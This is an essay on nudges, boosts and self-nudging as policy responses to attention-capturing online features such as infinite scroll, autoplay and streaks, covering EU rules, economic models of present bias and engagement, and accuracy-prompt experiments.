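# Nudges and boosts as policy responses to attention-capturing online design

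## What engagement-optimised design is, and what nudges and boosts are

Nudges and boosts are two ways of changing what people do without bans or charges. A nudge changes the setting in which people make a choice, while a boost teaches them a skill for making it. Behavioural scientists developed both ideas for older problems, such as diet, household saving and reading medical test results. Since about 2020 they have also proposed nudges and boosts as responses to online services that companies design, and continually test, to keep people using them. Lawmakers, especially in the European Union, have begun to write rules about these services.

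### How a service comes to hold attention

Many apps are free to use and funded by advertising, so their owners earn nothing from the time users spend elsewhere. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, describe the result as "smart, highly adaptive choice architectures" that serve commercial interests first. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose. Examples include the order of search results, the food placed at eye level in a canteen and a privacy setting that is ticked by default.

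A company can optimise a design for engagement without a theory of the human mind. It picks a metric that stands in for revenue but changes faster, such as minutes watched per day, clicks, or the share of users who come back the next day. It then runs A/B tests, which compare two designs by showing each to a random group of users. Suppose a video service is deciding whether the next video should start after five seconds or after ten. It gives each version to a million randomly chosen users and compares their average viewing time. If daily viewing varies between users with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 40 × √(2/1,000,000) minutes, or a little over three seconds. If users with the five-second version watch fifteen seconds more per day, the gap is more than four times that size, so the company can be confident that the gain is real. It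 keeps the five-second version and uses it as the baseline for the next test.

The figures are invented. No user would notice an extra fifteen seconds a day, but forty such gains would come to ten minutes if they simply added up. The test also measures only whether people watched for longer, not whether they were glad of it afterwards. A design that helped people find what they came for and leave would score badly. An engagement-optimised environment is an online service whose makers tune its design and ranking to raise time spent, clicks or return visits. It can come about without anyone at the company intending users to lose control.

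### The features in dispute

Most of the argument concerns a few attention-capturing features, design elements that prolong a visit or start a new one. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, by Spain's data protection authority (the AEPD) and its competition commission (the CNMC), highlights endless scrolling, streams of notifications and "Recommended for You" content. Autoplay and streaks are other examples.

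At the bottom of a page of search results, the reader must click to see more. Infinite scroll loads the next items before the reader gets there. This saves less than a second of clicking, but it removes the moment at which the reader had to decide whether to go on. Autoplay removes the same moment from the end of a video. It also reverses which choice takes effort, because the next video plays unless the viewer stops it.

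Notifications prompt people to open an app when they aren't using their phone. A buzz or a red badge is sometimes useful, such as when a friend has written. But the company can send the same buzz for a stranger's post or a sale, and it can test which wording and which hour bring most people back. A streak counts the consecutive days on which a user has done something, such as finishing a language lesson, and returns to zero after one missed day. This sets a daily deadline, and the longer the streak, the more users stand to lose by skipping a day, although they lose only the count. Shops use similar features. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) reports that the European Commission opened proceedings against the online retailer Shein in February 2026, partly over points and similar rewards for activity.

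Personalised ranking selects the material that the other features deliver. Software uses what this user and similar users have watched, clicked or skipped to predict which item is most likely to hold the user's attention, and puts that item first. In a feed sorted by date, someone who follows eighty accounts will eventually reach yesterday's posts and be caught up. A ranked feed that also draws on accounts the user does not follow has no such point. The Commission treated this endless supply as central when it investigated TikTok. TechCentral.ie reported the Commission's view that constant new content encourages scrolling and puts users' brains on "autopilot".

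These features depend on one another. Autoplay would quickly lose viewers if it played dull videos, and good ranking holds people longer when the next item appears automatically. A test that switches off one feature therefore measures the effect of removing it while all the others are still on.

Deceptive design is different from engagement-optimised design, though the two are often discussed together. A deceptive interface, also called a dark pattern, tricks or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by putting the cancel button behind three screens. Autoplay with a clear off switch beside it is not deceptive, but it may still keep people up late.

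### Nudge, boost and self-nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. They define a nudge as a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or significantly changing incentives. A ban on autoplay removes an option, and a charge for every hour after midnight changes an incentive, so neither is a nudge. In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) follow Sunstein in separating architectural nudges, such as defaults and placement, from educative ones, such as warnings and reminders. They also explain why Thaler and Sunstein called the approach "libertarian paternalism". It is paternalistic because an outside authority has decided which choice is better, but libertarian because people can still make the other one.

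The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff described boosts as an alternative to nudges in 2017. A boost builds a person's competence to make decisions or control their own behaviour. It can train the person or change their environment, for instance by presenting a risk in a form that is easier to reason about. The goal remains the person's own. If a boost teaches someone to read medical statistics, it has succeeded whether they accept the treatment or refuse it.

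A woman opens a video app in bed at eleven, meaning to watch one episode, and puts the phone down at half past one. Turning autoplay off by default would be a nudge, whether the company chose to do it or a law required it. The video would stop at the end of the episode, and she could easily press play or turn autoplay on for good. The default would work even if she had never heard of it, but the effect would probably disappear if the company reversed the setting.

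A boost would be a lesson, at school or on a web page, in how to find out which app she uses most late at night, silence its notifications, move its icon off the home screen and charge the phone in the kitchen. The lesson doesn't change the app, so her evenings will change only if she acts on what she learned.

Suppose she rearranges her phone on Sunday afternoon. This is a self-nudge, a change she makes to her surroundings to serve her own goal. At eleven that night it works on her much as a default would, through small obstacles and missing cues, but she put them there herself. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in *Cognition in Online Environments*, describes self-nudging as a strategy of "situational self-control". Kozyreva and colleagues class it as a boost, which is reasonable from a policymaker's point of view, since a government can teach the skill but only the user can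 rearrange the phone. If she buys a new phone, the default comes with the app and her home screen layout may be lost, but she keeps the skill, provided she still cares to use it.

Some related measures are harder to classify. A message after an hour of viewing is an educative nudge. It reminds her of the time but teaches her nothing she could use elsewhere. A daily limit whose passcode only her sister knows is a commitment device, a restriction she has placed on her own later choices, and it is much harder to undo than a moved icon. Autoplay that is *on* when she installs the app is also a default, and it steers her by the same mechanism as the nudge, but towards the company's goal.

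### Bringing the tools online

In 2020 two groups of researchers, both including Hertwig and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, set out how nudges and boosts might work on the internet. One group, based largely at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin, also included Sunstein. Its proposal uses cues, meaning information that could help a reader judge a post. Cues in the content itself are hard for software to detect, and language tools of the time had trouble with irony and confused extremist messages with messages written to oppose them. The group therefore used cues from the context, such as what an article cites, who cites it, and how many people saw a post and passed it by. A nudge draws attention to such a cue on the screen, and a boost teaches people to look for it themselves.

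For news articles, the nudge displays the sources that a piece cites and the date it first appeared. The boost is a short decision tree adapted from the habits of professional fact-checkers. The reader checks in turn whether the article links to outside references, whether the links lead to relevant, reputable pages, whether the source can be identified, and whether an independent search turns up other reports of the story. At the first "no", the reader stops and judges the article unreliable.

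For ranked feeds, the group proposed a design in which each item shows the score that determined its place, broken down into recency, likes, references and friends' reactions, and users can change the weights. The corresponding boost is self-nudging towards better information.

On social media, people see the reactions of a like-minded circle and mistake them for public opinion. The nudge is to show how many people have seen a post alongside how many liked it. In the group's mock-up, a post with 456 likes also shows that 125,000 people have seen it, so readers can tell that few of those who saw it liked it. The boost is a small diagram of how the post travelled from its source to the reader, including the depth and breadth of the chain, so that the reader can learn to judge credibility from a post's history.

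The group also gave a reason why regulators need their own behavioural research, independent of the industry. European data protection law required websites to obtain consent before tracking people but let companies design how people gave it, and many websites used pre-ticked boxes or treated inactivity as consent.

Kozyreva and colleagues take a broader view, sorting the difficulties of online life into four types: persuasive and manipulative choice architectures, information filtered by algorithms, false and misleading content, and distracting environments. Besides nudges and boosts, they describe "technocognition", which is technology designed using psychological findings. Their example is adding friction, a small delay or extra effort, before someone shares offensive material. They focus mainly on boosts and recommend four.

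- Self-nudging, which gives people more control over their digital surroundings.
- Deliberate ignorance, a decision not to take in certain information at all. The Max Planck Institute now teaches a close relative, "critical ignoring", as the skill of choosing what to ignore and where to spend one's attention.
- Simple decision aids for assessing content, of the same family as the fact-checker's tree.
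- Inoculation, which shows people a manipulative technique in advance so that they recognise it later.

They prefer boosts partly because of the power companies hold. Companies have the data and the money and control the interface, so a public body that tries to out-design them is at a large disadvantage. But a company cannot remove a user's skills by redesigning its app. They add that boosts are probably the least paternalistic instrument a government has, and the most likely to outlast the next change in technology. The argument about power is a good one against relying on voluntary nudges, but it is weaker against defaults imposed by law, because companies must then build the design the public body chooses.

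The two proposals share a concern with truth. Most of their cues and exercises help people decide whether to believe or forward something. Only a few, mainly self-nudging, deliberate ignorance and the adjustable feed, address how long people stay online. A reader can learn to spot unreliable articles and still stay up late reading them. Both proposals also described possible interventions more than they tested them. Sunstein and his co-authors acknowledged this, calling empirical evidence "urgently needed".

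### The case for boosting, restated

In 2025 Hertwig took a harder line on nudging, writing with the health psychologists Susan Michie and Robert West and the social psychologist Stephen Reicher. They argue that nudging rests on a "deficit" model of people as biased, inattentive and weak-willed, and works by exploiting those same flaws. They trace the model to one reading of the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality". Simon held that people with limited time and knowledge often reach decisions that are good enough for their circumstances. Hertwig and his colleagues say later researchers turned this into a catalogue of errors. The four want policy to build instead on people's competence and their capacity to act together. They argue that agency matters ethically because autonomy is impossible without it, and practically because people who do not understand how a measure works on them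 cannot take it over. The effect may then fade, or people may resist it or compensate for it elsewhere.

Hertwig and colleagues' best examples of boosts come from outside the online world. Few people can say what a positive test result means when told that a disease affects 1% of the population and that the test catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. The answer is easier to see in counts. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people, so 9 of the 108 people who test positive are ill, or one in twelve. Hertwig and colleagues cite studies in which training people to convert percentages into counts worked better than teaching them the formula, and the effects lasted longer. They also cite a meta-analysis that is more relevant to late-night phone use, in which twelve self-control strategies for money, such as waiting before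 a purchase, together reduced spending and increased saving. Their online example is lateral reading, in which people do as fact-checkers do and leave a page to see what others say about its source.

The worry about fading effects matters less for autoplay that is off by default than for a one-off message, because the default stays in place every night. The paper also lists reasons why governments like nudges, including that nudging spares them a fight with corporate interests. For mandatory defaults online, that seems to me backwards, because a law that turns autoplay off would bring governments into conflict with some of the largest companies in the world, while a school lesson about phones would not. If a policy's convenience for governments is a reason to be suspicious of it, boosts such as that lesson deserve some suspicion too.

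### The word "addictive"

European Union legal texts call attention-capturing features "addictive design", a term that became openly disputed in November 2026. On 11 November, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published *Addictive online design* (2026). *Addictive online design* describes such design as "aimed at captivating attention and maximising user engagement", and treats problematic use as a possible result. This definition depends on designers' intentions, so a feature can meet it without making anyone ill.

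A day later, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank in Washington, replied to the Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would cover these features. It called addictive design a "made-up category". Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause addiction. He added that if "addictive" means leading to compulsive or excessive use, books and television may qualify as well. TikTok prefers the term "persuasive design", according to the Brussels Times article *US tech giants pressuring EU to keep us addicted to social media*.

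Grady is right that social media disorder is absent from psychiatry's diagnostic frameworks, as Psychiatric Times (2026) also notes. Laboratory evidence supports him too. Gunschera and colleagues (2026) tested whether social media use shows marks of established addictions. People who reported being addicted to social media did not show one such mark, which is continuing to pursue a reward after it has lost its value. Another result was the opposite of what a leading theory of how addiction changes the brain's response to rewards predicts. But a nudge or a boost needs no diagnosis to justify it. It is enough that many people use a service for longer than they themselves think good, which is a question about their preferences.

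The *Lancet Psychiatry* Commission, an international panel of experts convened by the journal, went much further than the Joint Research Centre's definition. The panel wants governments to recognise problematic internet use as a global public health problem and to regulate features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un problema* (2026) by SMC España, a Spanish science press office. It considers the evidence sufficient to justify these steps, despite the gaps. The panel estimates that problematic internet use affects over 10% of the world's population, as reported in *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features* (Wilkins, 2026).

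That number covers gambling, gaming and compulsive spending, so it is not an estimate of how many people infinite scroll has harmed. The Irish Times, in *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026), adds pornography and "cyberchondria", the compulsive searching of symptoms. Wiesboeck, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a narrower figure from a World Health Organization report on Europe, in which 11% of adolescents reported problematic social media use.

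José César Perales, an experimental psychologist at the University of Granada, severely criticised the panel's work in comments to SMC España. He points out that it is a position paper with no new study, that its literature review is selective, and that the panel left out the field's better-known sceptics. He also argues that people do so many different things on the internet that "problematic internet use" makes about as much sense as "problematic use of the urban environment". Gambling disorder is a disorder whether it occurs in a casino or on a phone, and Perales fears that a catch-all category will make it look milder than it is.

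Will Mbioh, a legal scholar at the University of Kent, criticises the addiction model of online design in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act* (2025). The EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, refers to design that may "cause" or "stimulate" addictive behaviour. Mbioh argues that the Act holds two incompatible views of users, treating them as conditioned by platform features, like Pavlov's dogs, but also as able to open a settings menu and turn those features off. An off switch will not help much if the conditioning is that strong, and conditioning cannot fully explain people's behaviour if they are able to use the switch.

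The contradiction is real but perhaps weaker than Mbioh suggests. People with present bias give immediate rewards more weight than they would when planning ahead, so someone who loses control at midnight can still decide sensibly at noon, and a setting she chooses then may still hold that night. His other objection is harder to answer. Some heavy users, particularly those who are anxious, depressed or lonely, use social media to cope, and removing autoplay does not make them less lonely. Mbioh would therefore treat these features as "risk multipliers" and put most of the effort into counselling, early help in schools, community services and more secure housing and income. He still supports having attention-seeking features off by default, which also helps people who would never open the settings menu.

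## Theory: when nudges and boosts should help, and when they should not

A woman who intends to watch one episode but keeps watching until 1:30 a.m. has acted against her own plan. Economists usually explain this behavior by present bias or habit. Both can be at work at once, but they imply different things about what effect a countermeasure will have and how long that effect will last.

### Present bias and habit

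The standard economic model assumes that people discount the future at a steady rate, so each further day of delay reduces the value of an outcome by the same percentage. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) shows that this assumption cannot account for even mild everyday impatience. At a steady rate, someone who cares 1% more about today than tomorrow would give a day one year away a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026. That person would care roughly forty times more about today than about the same day next year, which nobody does.

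Their model of present bias adds one number, β, to ordinary discounting. An outcome happening now has a weight of 1, and an outcome x days away has a weight of β × δ^x. The daily discount factor δ is very close to 1, and β is an extra penalty on everything that isn't happening now. The weight therefore drops sharply between now and later, then declines slowly.

Suppose one more session is worth 5 to the woman while she watches, the tiredness it causes tomorrow is a loss of 6, and her β is 0.7. At midnight the tiredness feels like a loss of only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so she sees a net gain of 0.8 and keeps watching. At noon both the session and the tiredness are in the future, so β shrinks them equally. She compares 5 with 6 and decides against the session. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge her welfare from the noon perspective, with β set to 1, and by this standard the session leaves her 1 worse off. They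 admit that economists have no agreed standard for judging welfare in such cases, but they expect this one to be accepted.

It also matters whether she knows this about herself. A naive user believes every day at noon that tonight she will stop after one episode. A sophisticated user expects to keep watching, so she has a reason to look for an off switch or a daily limit. Naive users will mostly not use tools that they have to turn on themselves.

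But self-knowledge does not always help. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) studied activities that a person does exactly once. When the cost comes first, people who foresee their self-control problems procrastinate less than people who do not. When the reward comes first, they are more likely to act too soon. Someone who wants to save the last episode of a series for Saturday, but knows she will give in on Friday, may see little point in holding out on Thursday. A lesson that convinced people their self-control was weak, without giving them any way to act on that knowledge, could make things worse.

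Habit means that using a service today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. In a simple model from *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), satisfaction depends on today's time minus d times the time spent earlier, where d is the addictiveness of the service. If a person used to spend an hour a day and d is 0.5, an hour today satisfies her only as much as half an hour would have at the start. Habit doesn't require present bias, and O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that economists sometimes attribute behaviour to present bias when it has other causes, including habit. The difference matters for policy because a month of lighter use should weaken a habit, but present bias will be just as strong afterwards.

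### Why maximising engagement can make users worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens if a platform wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees that the guests have finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it to please them. The host would have been right to refill a bowl of salad, but some of the guests were hoping there would be no more chips.

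Kleinberg and his co-authors model each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive one reacts to the item on the screen and, with probability p, goes straight on to the next item without any decision to stay. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective one decides whether to leave. After each item, the reflective one still wants more with probability q, the "span". While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average. For every item viewed, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they could be doing instead.

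A session then has a part the user wants, lasting 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an overrun of p/(1 − p) items that bring her nothing:

- Items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective self foresees it and does not open the app at all. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that she wants five items. This is what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes:

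| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that tested the settings in the table in order would see engagement rise at every step until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. If the company had instead improved its content so that the span rose to 0.9, with no moreishness, the user would again watch ten items, but her net benefit would be 10. Because the sessions are equally long, a company that looks only at session length cannot tell which change it has made.

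People can also spend longer on worse content without acting on impulse. Suppose a set of repair videos answers a viewer's question in two videos on average, each worth 5 to her, for a net benefit of 8 after subtracting 1 per video for her time. A padded version takes five videos worth 2 each, for a net benefit of 5. A platform that chooses by viewing time would pick the padded version. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content, it either is more moreish or holds people's interest for longer with less valuable items.

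Some moreishness can be worth having, because gripping material is often also better. If v rises from 2 to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, the user's net benefit rises from 5 to 6, even though she now overruns by one item. A platform that tried to eliminate every regretted minute could therefore reduce moreishness too far. The model gives a reason to look at other evidence, such as satisfaction surveys, or whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit.

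The model leaves out habit and makes the substantial assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. It also assumes, generously, that the platform wants the best for its users. That assumption strengthens the argument, because if even a well-meaning company can harm its users by using viewing time as its guide, better intentions will not fix the problem unless the company also changes what it measures.

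### Whom friction helps

A pause before the midnight session would add friction, causing the woman irritation equal to 1. The session gives her 5 now and takes away 6 tomorrow, which she discounts to 4.2. With the pause it comes to 5 − 1 − 4.2 = −0.2, so she stops and avoids a net loss of 1. She would still choose a session worth 7, which comes to 7 − 1 − 4.2 = 1.8. A different user, with no present bias, values a session at 6.5 and would gain 0.5 from it without the pause. With the pause it comes to 6.5 − 6 − 1 = −0.5, so this user gives up a worthwhile session.

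So the same pause helps one user and harms another. It can also harm the person it is meant for. If a session is worth 5.5 to the woman with present bias, she continues despite the pause (5.5 − 1 − 4.2 = 0.3) and ends up 1.5 worse off instead of 0.5. A friction of 1.8 would stop exactly the sessions she would turn down at noon, but she would also face it in every session she kept, including the good ones. *Can't Stop* (2026), an experiment on infinite scrolling in short-video apps, reports that people with low self-control and high impulsivity benefited from an explicit pop-up but not from either of two gradual designs, which fits the idea that friction can be too gentle.

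Whether friction helps overall depends on the mix of users. Suppose some are like the woman with the session worth 5, who gains 1 from friction, and the rest are like the one with the session worth 6.5, who loses 0.5. Friction then does more good than harm only if more than a third of users have present bias. Real users vary at least this much. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems cause less than ten minutes of excess use a day for 22% of their participants and more than an hour for 32%.

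Economists have found the same problem with nudges offline. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a nudge makes people better off depends on how it changes the spread of their mistakes as well as on its average effect on behaviour, because a label may sway careful buyers who had no mistake to correct. In the paper's experiments, labels reduced purchases of sugary drinks and of cars with poor fuel economy, but may still have lowered welfare. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) examines reports that compare a household's energy use with that of other households. The reports raised welfare, but the usual way of evaluating them overstated the gain by ignoring costs to recipients. Sending them only to well-chosen households would have doubled the gain. Online services already hold the kind of data needed for such targeting,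 but regulators usually do not.

A break in the feed works a little differently from a toll. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat it as an item with low moreishness and low value that does not use up the user's interest, so it gives the reflective self a chance to decide whether to continue. In the example from the table, suppose one item in five is a break that has no value and lasts as long as a video. The net benefit rises from 0 to 1.75 for the user whose moreishness was 0.83, but falls from 5 to 3.75 for the user with no impulse problem. Shorter breaks would reduce her benefit by less.

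The model also predicts that the same break will shorten sessions a lot when the content is moreish but hardly at all when it isn't. Autoplay lengthens sessions, and this effect should also be larger for moreish content. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, that suggests the gossip is more moreish. A trial on one service is therefore an uncertain guide to the effect on another, even if the button is identical.

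### Predictions that separate the tools

A nudge's effect should mostly end once the nudge is gone, while a boost's effect should persist and carry over to services the lesson didn't cover. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) list the reversibility of effects as one of the differences between the two.

Habit complicates the first prediction because a nudge's effect can outlast the nudge. Hertwig (2017), in *When to consider boosting*, accepts that a nudge people meet every day, such as a rearranged canteen, may leave a routine that persists after the old layout returns. Similarly, someone who spends two months without autoplay might keep watching less after it comes back, even though she has learned no skill. A better test is whether the effect transfers to an unfamiliar app. Researchers could turn autoplay back on for one group, compare it with a group that had taken a lesson, and then give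 both groups a new app. A skill should still help with the new app, while a weaker habit on the old service should help little.

The best evidence of persistence comes from the training in medical statistics. Hertwig reports that people who had taken less than two hours of it performed as well fifteen weeks later. But this result concerns solving a problem when asked. Putting down a phone at midnight is harder, because people often fail to do what they intend. A boost for self-control has to include a way to act on the intention, such as moving the charger to the kitchen.

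Boosts also need motivation and time, while defaults need neither. Hertwig describes an app that parents who were anxious about mathematics used to do short number stories with their children at bedtime. After a school year, the children were almost three months ahead of a comparison group, but the gain depended on families continuing the stories.

Present bias makes this a particular problem for boosts aimed at self-control. Suppose the woman in the earlier example can take a lesson that requires effort worth 5 now and saves 6 later. Planning ahead, she wants to take it. On Sunday afternoon, the saving feels like 4.2 and the effort still feels like 5, so she puts it off. If she is naive, she expects to do it next Sunday. Voluntary lessons may therefore fail to reach the people with the strongest present bias, who have the most to gain from them. A school can solve this by scheduling the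 lessons at a fixed hour, although the pupils then have no choice about attending.

### Hertwig's rules for choosing

Hertwig sets out six rules for policymakers deciding between the two tools.

1. If people lack the ability or the motivation to learn a skill, nudge.
2. If policymakers are unsure what people want, if people want different things, or if one person has conflicting goals, boost.
3. If a nudge works only when people don't notice it, boost instead.
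4. If governments do not always act in citizens' interests, or if they let companies build "toxic" choice architectures, boost.
5. If the aim is behaviour that lasts and carries over to other settings, boost.
6. If one tool carries a serious risk of unintended harm, consider the other.

He treats the first four as requirements that no other advantage can outweigh, and weighs the last two alongside other advantages and disadvantages.

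For attention-capturing features, rules 1 and 4 conflict. A feed tuned to hold attention is plausibly a toxic choice architecture, which calls for a boost, but people use it when they are tired and have little motivation to apply a skill, which calls for a nudge. Hertwig treats both rules as requirements, so they don't determine which policy to choose. Self-nudging, which he recommends, partly avoids this conflict because users need motivation only once, at a time they choose.

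Rule 2 depends on what counts as a conflict. Hertwig's example is a parent torn between saving for retirement and paying for a child's education, who would endorse both goals on reflection. If late-night viewing is only an impulse, as in the model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, then turning autoplay off by default risks fewer errors than the rule implies. But for a parent who has no other time to herself, watching late may be a considered choice, in which case the rule applies in full. Policymakers cannot tell these two kinds of user apart using viewing data alone.

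For rule 6, Hertwig gives the example of a diner who is steered towards salad at lunch and later feels entitled to extra snacks. The online equivalent would be closing one app and opening another, so a trial that measures time in a single app could miss the harm. He also cites an analysis he co-authored, in which policymakers avoid training people out of a bias because it may be useful for a later nudge. He leaves open whether real governments behave like this.

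Hertwig does not expect boosts to be enough. In *Beyond Nudging*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, he calls them a "first line of response" while industry interests slow regulation. He says that competent citizens alone will not solve the problem of the attention economy.

### Platforms can redesign around a nudge

Suppose a law requires the pause, which makes watching worth 1 less to the woman. A session worth 5 is no longer enough to keep her watching, and viewing falls. The company keeps testing its ranking and finds a mix of videos worth 5.3 to her in the moment. Now 5.3 − 1 − 4.2 = 0.1, so she continues. If we count tomorrow's tiredness in full, she loses 1.7, compared with 1 before the law.

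Turning off autoplay has a similar weakness. Having to choose the next video interrupts the viewer's impulse, but in the extended version of Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, any thumbnail she sees while choosing can trigger it again. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten will is 89%.

Research on reducing overuse can also help platforms keep users. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of short-video users and finds that recommending more varied content can reduce addictive behaviour. It adds that platforms could use the same mechanisms to grow, by scheduling videos so that users stay for the long term without burning out.

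*Can't Stop* warns against judging an intervention only by the time it saves. Users dismiss interventions that annoy them, so platforms have reason to prefer unobtrusive, weak ones. A weak intervention can satisfy a rule about average use without helping the most impulsive users. *Can't Stop* recommends that regulators set measurable outcomes, such as low dismissal rates, instead of prescribing designs, and that audits report results separately for people with low self-control. An outcome target is harder to evade than a design requirement, but a company could still lower its dismissal rate by making a pop-up awkward to close.

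Ichihashi and Kim treat redesign as the central problem. In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to be. More addictive design makes a service less worth joining but harder to stop using after joining. In the example they plot, a single platform facing a user with plenty of time sets its addictiveness at about 0.31. She gives it one unit of attention and is no better off than if she had never joined. If a rule limits her to 0.69 units, she would use all of that even on a platform with no addictive design, so the platform gains nothing from such design and drops it. This response works in her favour, and she ends up 0.15 better off.

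The limit does less when there are two platforms. Each can still take minutes from the other by becoming more addictive, and in the model both always do so to some degree. When attention is scarce, competition therefore leaves users worse off than a monopoly would. Ichihashi and Kim compare this to the overuse of a common resource, except that users can refuse to join. They also find that if addictive features are expensive enough to develop, all the platforms would earn more under a shared cap on addictiveness, so some companies might welcome a rule that also bound their rivals.

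### When each person stays because others do

Ichihashi and Kim's model has only one user, so it leaves out one of the main reasons people stay on social media, which is that their friends are there. Suppose all 25 pupils in a class use the same app. Each loses 3 units of wellbeing through lost sleep, but a pupil who quit alone would lose 5 by missing out on plans and jokes. Each pupil therefore keeps using the app, although all of them would prefer that nobody used it.

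None of these pupils has present bias, so a boost that gave them perfect self-control would change nothing. A nudge that persuaded one of them to leave would make that pupil worse off by 2. If the loss from being absent is proportional to the number who remain, leaving becomes worthwhile for a pupil only once at least ten of the other 24 have gone, and the rest then have reason to follow. Economists have tried to measure traps of this kind by asking what people would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave a platform at once.

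Escaping such a trap takes coordination. Hertwig and colleagues argue that behavioural policy focuses too narrowly on individuals. Their main example is the first pandemic lockdown in Britain. Officials had feared that people would soon tire of staying at home, but compliance remained high, which researchers later attributed to a sense of shared identity. Lockdown was legally enforced, however, so it gives only a rough idea of what a class or a group of parents could achieve by agreement. A default can also help people coordinate, provided it applies to everyone at once. For example, if notifications were off overnight by default on every pupil's phone, nobody would expect a reply before morning.

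## Online experiments on judging and sharing content

Most online tests of boosts measure how people judge and share content, and few measure how long they stay. A typical participant reads a set of headlines, says which ones are true or which she would share, and finishes when the headlines run out. Someone watching videos at midnight may correctly judge that the next episode is good but still need to stop, and nobody is asking her a question that would remind her to.

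Skill at judging content could even lengthen a visit, because checking sources takes time. The experiments still provide evidence on two things that measures against overuse also depend on: whether a reminder can bring back a goal that someone has lost sight of while scrolling, and whether people apply a taught skill without being prompted.

### Accuracy prompts in surveys

An accuracy prompt is a nudge that gets people thinking about truth shortly before they decide what to share, without telling them which stories are false. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines, half of them false, and asked some participants which were accurate and others which they would consider sharing. Participants rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only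 6 points more likely to consider sharing them. For example, 16% of Republicans believed a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests, but 51% would have considered sharing it. Yet when asked how important it was to share only accurate content, participants most often chose "extremely important".

The proposed explanation is inattention. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe it with a formula for the value a person expects from sharing an item x:

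U(x) = −a₁ × β_F × F(x) + a₂ × β₂ × C₂(x) + … + a_k × β_k × C_k(x)

F(x) stands for how false the item is, and each C(x) for another quality, such as being funny or flattering one's party. Each β measures how much the person cares about that quality. Each a is 1 if she is thinking about the quality and 0 if she isn't, and she can think about only a few at once. Suppose a false story loses 4 points for being false, and gains 2 for flattering her party and 1 for being funny. If she can think about only two qualities and thinks about party and humour, the total is 3 and she shares the story. If she thinks about party and truth, the total is −2 and she doesn't share it. A prompt makes a₁ more likely to be 1 but doesn't change any β.

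In this model, someone who shares a false story has forgotten a goal, so a reminder is enough. Present bias is harder to treat with reminders, because the woman at midnight may remember that she will be tired tomorrow and still give that tiredness only 70% of its weight. A prompt that improves what people share therefore won't necessarily help them go to bed.

To test the idea, Pennycook and his co-authors asked participants to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline, supposedly for a different study, and then say how likely they were to share 24 other headlines. In two experiments with a total of about 1,500 people, this prompt at least doubled the gap between willingness to share true headlines and willingness to share false ones, because participants were less willing to share the false ones. A third experiment included a group who rated how funny a headline was, which made no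 difference. In a fourth, participants judged the accuracy of every headline just before deciding whether to share it. From the results, Pennycook and his co-authors attribute 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33% to people mistakenly believing the headlines and 16% to people sharing headlines they knew were false.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, pooled all 20 experiments that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Including the unpublished experiments removed the risk of publication bias within their own work. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy prompts lowered the average intention to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309, or by about 10%, and did not significantly change intentions to share true ones. "Sharing discernment", the gap between intentions to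 share true and false headlines, increased by 72%, but that percentage is large because the gap was small at the start, rising from about 0.05 to about 0.09.

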